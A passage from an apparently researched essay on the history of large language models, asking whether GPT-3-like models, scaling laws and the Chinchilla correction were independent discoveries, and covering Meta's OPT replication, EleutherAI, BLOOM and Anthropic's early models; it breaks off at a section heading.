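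Luan had been on the winning side, and he observed Google's credit market after leaving OpenAI, not while OpenAI was making GPT-3. A Google team was also able to get 1,024 chips for a month in 2019 to train Meena. But at Meena's pace, those chips would have needed 84 days to match GPT-3's compute, and a market that divided compute into small shares would be most likely to fail on a request that large. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, has made a similar criticism, recalling in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he wrote a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". The memo may date from after PaLM, so it is better evidence that the problem was real than that it held Google back in 2019.

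If Luan is right, Google's advantages in chips and talent did not guarantee that it would build a model like GPT-3 early. Someone had to persuade the company to concentrate them on one model, which is easier once a competitor has shown what such a model can do.

### What GPT-3 changed at Google

Google's own account of PaLM's purpose begins with an idea called Pathways. In October 2021 Dean described it as a way to "train a single model to do thousands or millions of things", according to AIwire (2022). He wanted a model that would combine its existing skills to learn new tasks faster. Google Research had its own reasons to want such a model, and T5 had already put many language tasks into one format in 2019. But Dean announced the plan well over a year after GPT-3 had shown that one model could handle dozens of tasks from prompts alone.

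Narang and Chowdhery credit GPT-3 with first showing that large language models could do few-shot learning, and they describe PaLM's design as a "well-established recipe". That recipe was not well established at Google in early 2020, when the company's largest well-known dense model was T5, which had 11 billion parameters and a different design. Expertise also moved between OpenAI and Google. The PaLM announcement thanks Luan and Rewon Child, and Child was a co-author of the GPT-3 paper. PaLM therefore fails the test of independence on both published results and staff.

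The case for independent development is much stronger for the other models. GShard and Switch Transformer continued work that had begun in 2017, and GPT-3 had little influence on either. GPT-3 had some influence on LaMDA, but Meena had already given Google a reason to build a larger dialogue model, and LaMDA needed only about three times Meena's compute. Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have trained a dense conversational model with around 100 billion parameters, though perhaps not by January 2022.

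Such a model might then have led Google to few-shot learning by accident. LaMDA was trained on general web text, and the GLaM team trained a dense network of exactly LaMDA's shape to serve as a baseline in its few-shot comparisons. Researchers with a model like that would sooner or later have tried putting worked examples in the prompt, especially since GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of the effect. Without GPT-3, it is harder to imagine Google using eight times GPT-3's compute to train a dense model for few-shot learning, because its own research had been heading towards models that activated only a small part of their network at a time.

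## Scaling laws and DeepMind's Chinchilla

OpenAI based its decision to build very large models on scaling laws, which are formulas for a model's prediction error. Groups at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI published such formulas between December 2017 and January 2020, all before the GPT-3 paper. Scaling laws are the best candidate in this history for a true multiple discovery. The advice OpenAI drew from its formula contained a mistake, which DeepMind corrected in March 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. By then several labs had made the same mistake in their largest models, which helps to show that they had followed OpenAI.

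### Three groups measure the same pattern

Most scaling laws are power laws. Kaplan's team at OpenAI, for example, found that the loss falls in proportion to N^-0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Every doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results form a straight line, so researchers can extend it from cheap small models to predict the loss of an expensive large one.

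The Baidu group came first with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which measured how error falls with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into pieces, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model for each piece. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four fields. In next-word prediction, the exponent was about -0.066 for two quite different recurrent networks. A better design reduced error at every dataset size but did not make the power law steeper.

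Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied data and model size together. They worked with six sets of images and three of text, and proposed that

error = a/D^α + b/N^β + c,

where D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants to fit. The first term shrinks as the data grows, the second shrinks as the model grows, and c is the error that remains however large both become. Using models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted full-scale results with an average error under 5%. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

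Kaplan and his colleagues covered a much wider range in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found separate power laws for parameters, data and compute. They also asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, which neither of the other groups had done.

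### Who knew of whose work

In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues write that two groups "independently found" power laws for recurrent and transformer language models. They name Kaplan's team as the second group, but the first citation appears only as a question mark. The missing paper is probably Baidu's, which tested recurrent language models and is not in Gopher's reference list.

If so, "independently" is too strong. Kaplan and colleagues cite the Baidu paper and call it one of the closest to their own. The citation does not show when they first read it, but OpenAI also had a link to Baidu through its staff. Hestness and colleagues mention an earlier Baidu paper in which speech recognition improved with more data, following a power law. Its first author was Dario Amodei, who later guided Kaplan's project at OpenAI.

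Rosenfeld's group also knew the Baidu results, which they call the most relevant earlier work. The case for independence is better between Rosenfeld's group and Kaplan's. Rosenfeld and colleagues published in September 2019, four months before Kaplan's team at OpenAI, who write that they had already completed their own work when the paper appeared. The two groups also chose different formulas for the joint effect of data and model size, and OpenAI's has no constant for the error that remains however large both become. None of this work depended on GPT-3. If Kaplan's team are right about the dates, this was a multiple discovery, though both groups had Baidu's result to build on.

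### Kaplan's advice

Because training compute is roughly 6ND, a lab with a fixed budget that doubles its parameters must halve its tokens. Kaplan's team looked for the division that gives the lowest loss, and found that the best model size grows as

N ∝ C^0.73,

which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. A lab with ten times more compute should therefore make its model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times more text. Under this rule large models should stop training long before they have learned all they can. "Big models may be more important than big data", the team concluded.

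### Chinchilla's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question at DeepMind with more than 400 training runs. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways:

1. They trained models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
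2. They fixed nine levels of compute and trained models of different sizes at each. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so the losses formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. The valleys moved as C^0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses, and obtained C^0.46.

The formula in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss and E is the part that no model could remove, because language is not fully predictable. To find the best size for a given budget, one replaces D with C/6N and looks for the N at which the loss stops falling. There, a slightly larger model gains exactly as much from its extra parameters as it loses from having less text. The result is

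N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

This is the same formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed in 2019, with different letters. Hoffmann and colleagues cite neither Rosenfeld's group nor the Baidu group, and derive the formula from a standard way of dividing a model's error into parts. They may have rediscovered it, or they may have learned of it through Kaplan's paper, which they cite and which mentions Rosenfeld's work.

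*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found that the formula published for the third method did not fit it well. It also disputed DeepMind's margins of error. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent under the third method, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 under the second. With Besiroglu's constants, the third method gives 0.51, in line with the other two.

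For Gopher's compute, the published constants give an optimum of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The corrected constants give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model DeepMind built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested the main result and found that it held under sizable changes to the inputs, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

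### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two models' compute as equal. By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, 17% more than Gopher, but that difference should have only a small effect.

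| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| RACE (high-school reading) | 46.8% | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 71.2% | 61.3% | 72.3% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks. In March 2022, its MMLU score already exceeded what forecasters had expected by June 2023. It also beat GPT-3 on the two sets of factual questions where Gopher had trailed it. The TriviaQA scores here are for the version of the test OpenAI used, on which Gopher does somewhat better than on the version DeepMind first reported. Because Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, it also takes less compute to run and fine-tune.

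The extra text does not account for all the improvement. DeepMind used a better version of the Adam optimizer for Chinchilla and kept a 32-bit copy of its parameters, which avoided the rounding problem that had reduced Gopher's performance. A larger training set is also more likely to contain some of the test questions. The smaller runs provide a cleaner comparison. At 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size Kaplan's rule recommends and one of the size their own rule recommends, and the second was clearly better. They also repeated the second method on a public collection of web pages and on computer code, and found exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

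### Why Kaplan's estimate was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which training programs usually lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, and measured losses partway through. The learning rate was still high then, so the model looked worse than it would have after a shorter run with its own schedule. This made short training of small models look less useful than it was. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

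Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song found a different main cause in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan's team had left out the vocabulary table when counting parameters, and in a model with about 20 million parameters the table can make up half the total. As models grow, the rest of the network grows faster than the table. Leaving out the table therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does.

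To test this, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate results for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied. When they counted parameters as Kaplan had, they got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78, close to his 0.73. They then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted the embedding table and 0.74 when they left it out. Switching from Kaplan's learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, though it should have fallen if DeepMind's explanation were right. But these models were tiny, and schedules may matter more at larger sizes.

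Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with larger experiments in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They traced it to three causes: leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, which produces a probability for every item in the vocabulary; using the same optimizer settings for models of very different sizes; and too long a warm-up. During warm-up the learning rate climbs from near zero, so the model learns slowly. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would have finished its ideal training run before the warm-up ended. Porian's team, like Pearce and Song, found that the learning-rate decay DeepMind had blamed was not essential.

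Kaplan's error came from particular choices about what to count and which training settings to use. A second team running its own experiments might also have made mistakes, but it had little reason to make the same ones.

### What a shared error reveals

Scholars use copying mistakes to work out how old manuscripts descend from one another. If two manuscripts contain the same odd slip, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied the same faulty text. A shared correct line is weaker evidence, because both scribes may have had good originals.

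The same reasoning applies to language models. Large transformers work, so several teams could succeed with them independently, and their shared success is weak evidence for or against copying. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence of copying, unless something else led every team to make it.

The table shows how much text each model was trained on relative to its size. The last column gives the model size that would have used the same compute at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

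| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Better size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion |
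| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |

All five other models were more than three times too large for their compute. The labs could have taken this error from Kaplan's paper, which was public before GPT-3, or from GPT-3 itself. The number of training tokens helps to distinguish these two sources. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's fitted constants give between about 310 billion and 520 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, and between 100 billion and 170 billion tokens. OpenAI thus built a smaller model than its own rule implied and trained it on more text. A lab using only the rule had no particular reason to choose GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, yet AI21 and DeepMind both did.

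Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom had built Gopher, write that many recent models used about 300 billion tokens, following "Kaplan et al. (2020) and the training setup of GPT-3". This is clearer evidence of DeepMind's debt to OpenAI than the matching learning rates are.

PaLM is weaker evidence. It used eight times GPT-3's compute, with 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens. Kaplan's rule would have given 4.6 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Google therefore stayed close to GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters but did not copy its token count or apply Kaplan's exponent. Its researchers may have arrived at the ratio in another way.

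Even where the copying is clear, it involves only one setting, the number of training tokens. A lab that had planned a large model before May 2020 could still have borrowed a published token count instead of running its own experiments. The shared error is therefore evidence that the labs did not work independently, but the discovery could still have been overdetermined, meaning that other labs would have made it anyway.

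### Could hardware have produced the same ratios?

The low ratios may have an innocent explanation. A smaller model trained on more text needs more updates, which must run one after another. The two models' batch sizes imply that Chinchilla needed about nine times as many updates as Gopher. A lab with thousands of chips and little time might prefer a large model, because each update contains more work to share among the chips. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the most efficient size could reach the same loss in 45% fewer updates, using 20% more compute.

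But memory limits favor smaller models. Kaplan's team observed that hardware constraints usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than the team's rule advised, as Google had done with Meena. In 2019, Google trained T5-11B on about 90 tokens per parameter, so the chips of the time did not force anyone to use only one or two.

The hardware also varied too much to explain the shared token count. OpenAI, AI21 and DeepMind each used a different kind of chip, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of all three led to 300 billion tokens.

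DeepMind was not short of text either. It trained Gopher on only 12.8% of the tokens in MassiveText, and later trained Chinchilla on the same collection, repeating some parts of it. OpenAI and Naver had also left much of their text unused.

Training after March 2022 also suggests that labs had lacked knowledge more than equipment. Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, from 2023, was trained on about 143 tokens per parameter, and its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 1,875, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Meta deliberately went far beyond Chinchilla's ratio because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run. Better chips made such long training runs easier, but they had not improved a hundredfold since Gopher. Hardware may have made very large models more tempting in 2020 and 2021, but it does not explain why different labs settled on GPT-3's number.

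### Did another lab find the correction first?

The Baidu paper contains an early hint of Chinchilla's result. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size for predicting words grew roughly as D^0.69, where D is the amount of training data. If a model reads each token once, compute (C) then grows as D^1.69, and the best size grows as C^0.41. That exponent is closer to DeepMind's 0.50 than to OpenAI's 0.73. But the Baidu team looked for the best model for a given amount of data, and let it train for as long as it needed. They did not ask how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, so they had not found Chinchilla's result.

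Kaplan's team noted that Baidu had found data growing faster than model size, while they had found it growing more slowly, but they did not resolve the disagreement. They also reported a contradiction within their own results. To keep larger models from merely memorizing their training text, data would have to grow as about C^0.54, much faster than under the rule for efficient training. They calculated that the two trends would cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, only about three times GPT-3's compute, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They took this as a sign that the laws would break down somewhere, and speculated that models might by then have learned everything reliable that could be learned from text.

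DeepMind had another warning in Gopher's own results. When Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the smaller models followed a power law, but the 280-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the power law predicted, a pattern that insufficient training would produce.

No published evidence shows that another lab had worked out the correction before DeepMind. Other labs' choices suggest that most had not. Google announced PaLM, trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, in April 2022. Tsinghua began training GLM-130B in May, after the Chinchilla paper had come out, and still used only about three. Neither would have had much reason to train such a large model if it had known that a smaller one would do better.

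Other labs could have run these experiments. None of the runs in DeepMind's fixed-compute tests used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of GPT-3's total, though the compute adds up over hundreds of runs. Even so, nobody else published a correction in the 26 months between Kaplan's paper and DeepMind's, so on the public record the discovery is a singleton. OpenAI is the hardest case to judge, because it published no larger dense model in these two years from which to infer its preferred ratio. A company that discovered the better ratio privately could have saved money by keeping quiet, and would have gained little credit by announcing it after March 2022.

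## Meta's OPT and the open attempts to rebuild GPT-3

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a dense model with 175 billion parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe their "primary goal as a replication of GPT-3". Because Meta deliberately set out to rebuild an existing model from its published description, OPT is the clearest case of a rival model that was not a multiple discovery. It also gives some idea of how much work a rich lab still had to do once OpenAI had published the idea and most of the settings. EleutherAI and BigScience, which lacked a technology giant's budget, tried to build open models of the same kind.

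### What Meta copied and what it had to supply

OPT has 96 layers, 96 attention heads and 12,288 numbers per token, like GPT-3. Meta also used GPT-3's vocabulary, context window, β2 and weight decay, as well as OpenAI's test prompts. Zhang and colleagues say they stayed so close to OpenAI's settings for transparency and to reduce the risk of unstable training.

OpenAI had released neither its training text nor its training software, so Meta had to supply its own. It combined the training text from one of its earlier models, parts of the public Pile dataset, and conversations from Reddit. The team left out some parts of the Pile because they made small trial models unstable. After removing duplicates, it had about 180 billion tokens, so a 300-billion-token training run went through the text about 1.7 times.

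Meta's code divided the parameters and the Adam optimizer's running averages among all the processors, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM split the calculations within each layer. Together they let each of the 992 A100 processors run at up to 147 trillion operations per second, or 47% of its top speed.

Meta changed a few of OpenAI's training settings. Its highest learning rate was 1.2 × 10^-4, twice GPT-3's, and each update used 2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million.

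### Ten false starts

GPT-3's developers published little about what went wrong during training. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the company's development notes, including a 114-page logbook written by the engineers on duty.

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper. Five engineers had about 1,000 processors for three months. They calculated that the final run would take 33 days without interruptions, which left about two months for design and testing.

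Meta's team spent the first month on about ten runs that they abandoned. They began with settings from their lab's earlier work. When training went badly, they moved towards the settings in the GPT-3 paper, and often changed them back. A bug in the code that split each layer among several processors also spoiled some of the early tuning runs, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook. A bug and a bad setting can both produce a disappointing loss, so comparisons made before the team fixed the code were of little use. The GPT-3 paper could not have helped with the bug, which was in Meta's own software.

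### Runs 11 and 12

Run 11 was the first serious attempt at the full model, using the team's best guess for every setting. It was unstable, so the team dropped it for run 12, which also had trouble. The loss would sometimes shoot up and not come back down.

Part of the problem was the number format. Meta stored the parameters in FP16, a 16-bit format that can't represent very large or very small numbers. The numbers in the backward pass are often so small that FP16 would round them to zero. To prevent this, the training program uses a scaling factor:

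1. It multiplies the loss by the factor, which enlarges every number in the backward pass equally.
2. It divides the results by the same factor before changing the parameters.
3. If a number has become too large for the format, it skips the update and lowers the factor. After a series of successful updates, it raises the factor again.

The loss-scaling factor stays high in a healthy run, but in Meta's runs it sometimes collapsed towards zero, which removed the protection against rounding. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these collapses tended to accompany a rising loss and unusually large numbers in the network's last layer.

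Meta's engineers used this to rescue the run. They went back to a copy of the model saved when the factor was still at least 1 and after which the numbers in the last layer shrank. Then they lowered the learning rate and restarted. OpenAI's recipe lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve fixed in advance, whereas Meta's engineers had to change it repeatedly during training.

Meta's team also found, early in the run, that a tighter limit on the size of each update helped. They tried replacing Adam with a simpler procedure, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. They also replaced GeLU, a function inside each layer, with the simpler ReLU, so the finished OPT differs from GPT-3 in this respect.

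Meta may have caused some of this instability by using twice GPT-3's learning rate. It also didn't use bfloat16, which the A100 supports and which covers a much wider range of numbers than FP16. According to Teague's notes, this was an oversight.

### Broken machines

Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system restarted itself more than 70 times. Each time, training resumed from the last saved copy, losing any work done since. Over two months the team replaced more than 100 machines, though the run needed only 124 at once, assuming the usual eight processors per machine.

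Meta put the run's total arithmetic at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is more than the 3.15 × 10^23 that the 6ND formula gives, probably because Meta included recalculated intermediate results. At full speed the run would have taken

4.3 × 10^23 / (992 × 147 trillion) = 2.95 million seconds,

or 34 days. It actually lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes, estimates that training was running for only 52% to 59% of the time.

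Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook, so the team couldn't stop to test each change properly and settled most questions by debate. In a summary of a later talk, reproduced in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Zhang called experimentation at this scale "rather haphazard". Zhang had earlier worked at OpenAI on scaling up reinforcement learning, a different method of training, so the project could draw on some experience from OpenAI as well as on OpenAI's papers.

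### How close the copy came

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 tasks but averaged the results for only 14, because the other two seemed to favour either OPT or GPT-3 at every model size. OPT roughly matched GPT-3's average with no examples in the prompt and fell somewhat behind with one or more. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap. On one of the excluded tasks, the team could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service.

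OPT was better than GPT-3 at recognising hateful statements but more likely to write toxic text. The team suspected that both differences came from the unmoderated social media conversations in OPT's training text.

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier counted OPT as a successful replication of GPT-3, which under his definition requires scores within 2% of GPT-3's on the same benchmarks. He later said he would probably not classify it that way again, after other researchers told him that users found OPT much worse than GPT-3 in practice. However, OpenAI had improved GPT-3 since 2020, so some of these users may have been comparing OPT with a better model than the one Meta had copied.

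### The cost of the second GPT-3

Cottier also estimated what each project cost. The ranges in the table are those he was 90% confident contained the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
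| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The logbook supports the figures for OPT. If $2,500 an hour was the price of the whole cluster, 34 days of training cost about $2.0 million and three months of use about $5.5 million. The figures for GPT-3 are much less certain. Cottier's central estimate is that GPT-3's final run cost seven times as much as OPT's, but his ranges allow for anything from twice to 22 times as much.

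He attributes much of the fall to better chips. An A100 can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. The version Meta used is faster and has more than twice the memory, so it takes fewer chips to hold the model. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training OPT took 324 megawatt-hours, about a quarter of the energy used to train GPT-3.

Cottier thinks published research and free software had also made the technical challenge smaller. That may help to explain the smaller team, which included people who evaluated the model as well as the five engineers in Zhang's talk. But trial and error was still expensive. By his central estimates, Meta's total compute cost 3.5 times as much as its final run, and OpenAI's cost about four times as much.

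### GPT-NeoX-20B

Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by the independent research collective EleutherAI. The attempt fell well short of GPT-3's size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) presented a model with 20 billion parameters that anyone could download.

They did not have the resources to search for good settings, so they used GPT-3's as a guide. OpenAI had not trained a model of this size, so they chose a learning rate between those of its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They used the same batch size as the full GPT-3. They also made several changes to the design, such as running the attention step and the feed-forward network side by side, as Google did in PaLM. GPT-J, an earlier open model, had used this arrangement in 2021, which made its code run about 15% faster.

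The model read about 472 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × 20 billion × 472 billion = 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 18% of GPT-3's. That is 24 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. EleutherAI seems to have arrived there without a new theory. The loss on text outside the training set was still falling after one full pass through the data, so the team let training continue.

Lack of compute is the simplest explanation for why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave lent it 96 A100s, which performed 117 trillion operations per second each. At that speed, matching GPT-3's compute would have taken

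3.15 × 10^23 / (96 × 117 trillion) = 28 million seconds,

or 325 days, even without any failures. EleutherAI paid nothing for its processors and depended on what sponsors would give.

EleutherAI was plainly short of processors, while the paper by Black and colleagues offers little support for the idea that the group stopped for fear of hastening a race to build more powerful AI. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their release could speed up such work, but they judged that the benefits to safety and ethics researchers outweighed the risk. They also rejected the argument that only companies and governments should have large models. Their reasoning concerned a 20-billion-parameter model, and some of them may have felt differently about a larger one. By the time they published, GPT-3 was nearly two years old, and Meta's release a month later removed much of the reason to continue.

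EleutherAI never matched GPT-3, but its data may have mattered more than its model. The group had built the Pile, which supplied training text for at least three models close to GPT-3 in size. Meta and Tsinghua both took text from it, and AI21 confirmed privately to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile.

### BLOOM

BigScience did reach GPT-3's size, with public money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the project with French researchers in natural language processing. More than 1,200 people eventually registered, and hundreds contributed. French research agencies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer. In 2022, BigScience trained BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 of the machine's A100 GPUs for about three and a half months.

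| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion | 20 billion | 176 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 96 | 44 | 70 |
| Numbers per token | 12,288 | 12,288 | 6,144 | 14,336 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 472 billion | 366 billion |
| FLOP by formula | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 3.87 × 10^23 |

BLOOM was not meant to copy GPT-3 exactly. Its training text covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and volunteers who spoke the languages helped choose the sources. Its vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, five times as many as GPT-3's, to avoid splitting non-English words into too many pieces.

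Le Scao and colleagues also tested some choices that other labs had inherited from OpenAI. They compared several kinds of transformer and training task on models with a few billion parameters, and found that a next-token model like GPT-3 did best on new tasks right after training. To represent word order they chose ALiBi, which weakens the attention between two tokens the further apart they are. But BLOOM has the same peak learning rate, β2 and weight decay as GPT-3. The team had tried other values of β2 and weight decay on a trial model with 104 billion parameters, without benefit.

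That trial model, trained in FP16 on older V100s, had repeatedly become unstable. For the final run the team switched to bfloat16 and added a normalisation step just after the network turns tokens into lists of numbers. Tsinghua located many of GLM-130B's problems in the same part of the network. Smaller experiments had shown that the extra step made the model slightly worse at tasks when given no examples, but the team accepted this to gain stability. BLOOM's loss shot up only once, and training recovered quickly. One or two processors failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically.

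A low ratio of training tokens to parameters in a model from mid-2022 doesn't prove that its developers didn't know DeepMind had recommended a much higher one. BLOOM was trained on only 2.1 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla paper, which made the recommendation, came out while BLOOM was in training, too late to change the model's size. The team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the 341 billion it had planned.

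### Why the copy took 23 months

OPT appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, but most of that time passed before the project started. The three months Meta gave its engineers ended in early January 2022, so they must have begun around October 2021, some sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT almost four months after the engineers' deadline.

Cottier thinks the cost of compute and the difficulty of finding skilled people were the main obstacles to building models like GPT-3. This explanation fits EleutherAI and BigScience, which both needed sponsors, better than it fits Meta. By December 2021 Meta had trained a dense model with 13 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion, so it had experienced staff and many processors. It could also have afforded the estimated $49 million cost of GPT-3.

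Waiting made the work easier because better chips and software became available. In 2020, a team of five might not have been able to build the model in three months. But DeepMind, using older chips, and the much smaller AI21 had both built models at least as large before Meta began, so difficulty alone cannot explain why Meta waited so long to start.

Meta's priorities probably explain much of the delay. Copying a rival's model earns a lab little credit for originality, and Meta had other designs to pursue. Meta said it built OPT because outside researchers could not examine the existing large models, and that reason also became stronger as more companies built such models and kept them closed. Meta's case weakens one argument for overdetermination, because it shows that a lab could have the money, the chips and even the published recipe and still not build the model for more than a year.

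## Anthropic's early assistants

Anthropic described its first large language models in December 2021, nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper. Its founders had come from OpenAI, where several had led the work on GPT-3, so its models grew out of OpenAI's research rather than independently. But Anthropic used its models mainly to build an assistant, a language model prompted or further trained to hold a helpful dialogue. OpenAI, Google and DeepMind all published assistants in 2022, so the assistant is a separate candidate for a multiple discovery.

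### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues in December 2020. They incorporated Anthropic the following month, according to Thompson's *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* (2023). Amodei's sister Daniela, who had also worked at OpenAI, was another founder. Dario Amodei left because he wanted to build a model people could trust more, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

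The author lists show how much experience moved with them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was Anthropic's first paper on assistants. Eight of its 22 authors had co-written the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, and five of those eight had also co-written *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which had ten.

| Person | Work on GPT-3 | Co-wrote the scaling-law paper | Work on Anthropic's 2021 paper |
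|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Designed and led the research | Yes | Advised the project |
| Tom Brown | Built the training software and ran the training experiments | Yes | Led work on efficient training |
| Jared Kaplan | Predicted that a giant model would keep improving | Yes | Conceived and led the project |
| Sam McCandlish | Made the same prediction and led the analysis of scaling | Yes | Led the training of the language models |
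| Tom Henighan | Helped build the software for testing | Yes | Managed the computing cluster |
| Ben Mann | Worked on the training software and data | No | Built the chat interface and led data collection |
| Amanda Askell | Ran tests with human judges | No | Defined the aims for the assistant |
| Jack Clark | Led the analysis of ethical impacts | No | Advised the project |

These people had themselves bet that a larger model would be worth its cost, so they did not have to learn this from the GPT-3 paper. They also knew from experience how to train one. OpenAI kept many of the other authors, including Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, so from 2021 two companies had staff who had built GPT-3.

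### A smaller GPT-3 trained on more text

Anthropic trained seven dense models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens each. The largest therefore took

6 × 52 billion × 400 billion = 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 40% of GPT-3's training compute. Askell and colleagues say that they trained the models in a "substantially similar manner to GPT-3". Each model's width is 128 times its number of layers, a ratio they justify with Kaplan's scaling research and one that GPT-3 also has. Filtered Common Crawl pages supplied 55% of the training text, books about a third and Python code 10%. The context window was 8,192 tokens, four times as long as GPT-3's.

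Anthropic's largest model was trained on 7.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. Under Kaplan's rule, the same compute would have gone into a model at least three times as large. DeepMind published its correction to the rule three months later. The higher ratio does not show that Anthropic had already found the mistake, because the company trained every model on the same amount of text, whatever its size, and a smaller model is also cheaper to run as a chat assistant in constant use.

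### An assistant made from a prompt

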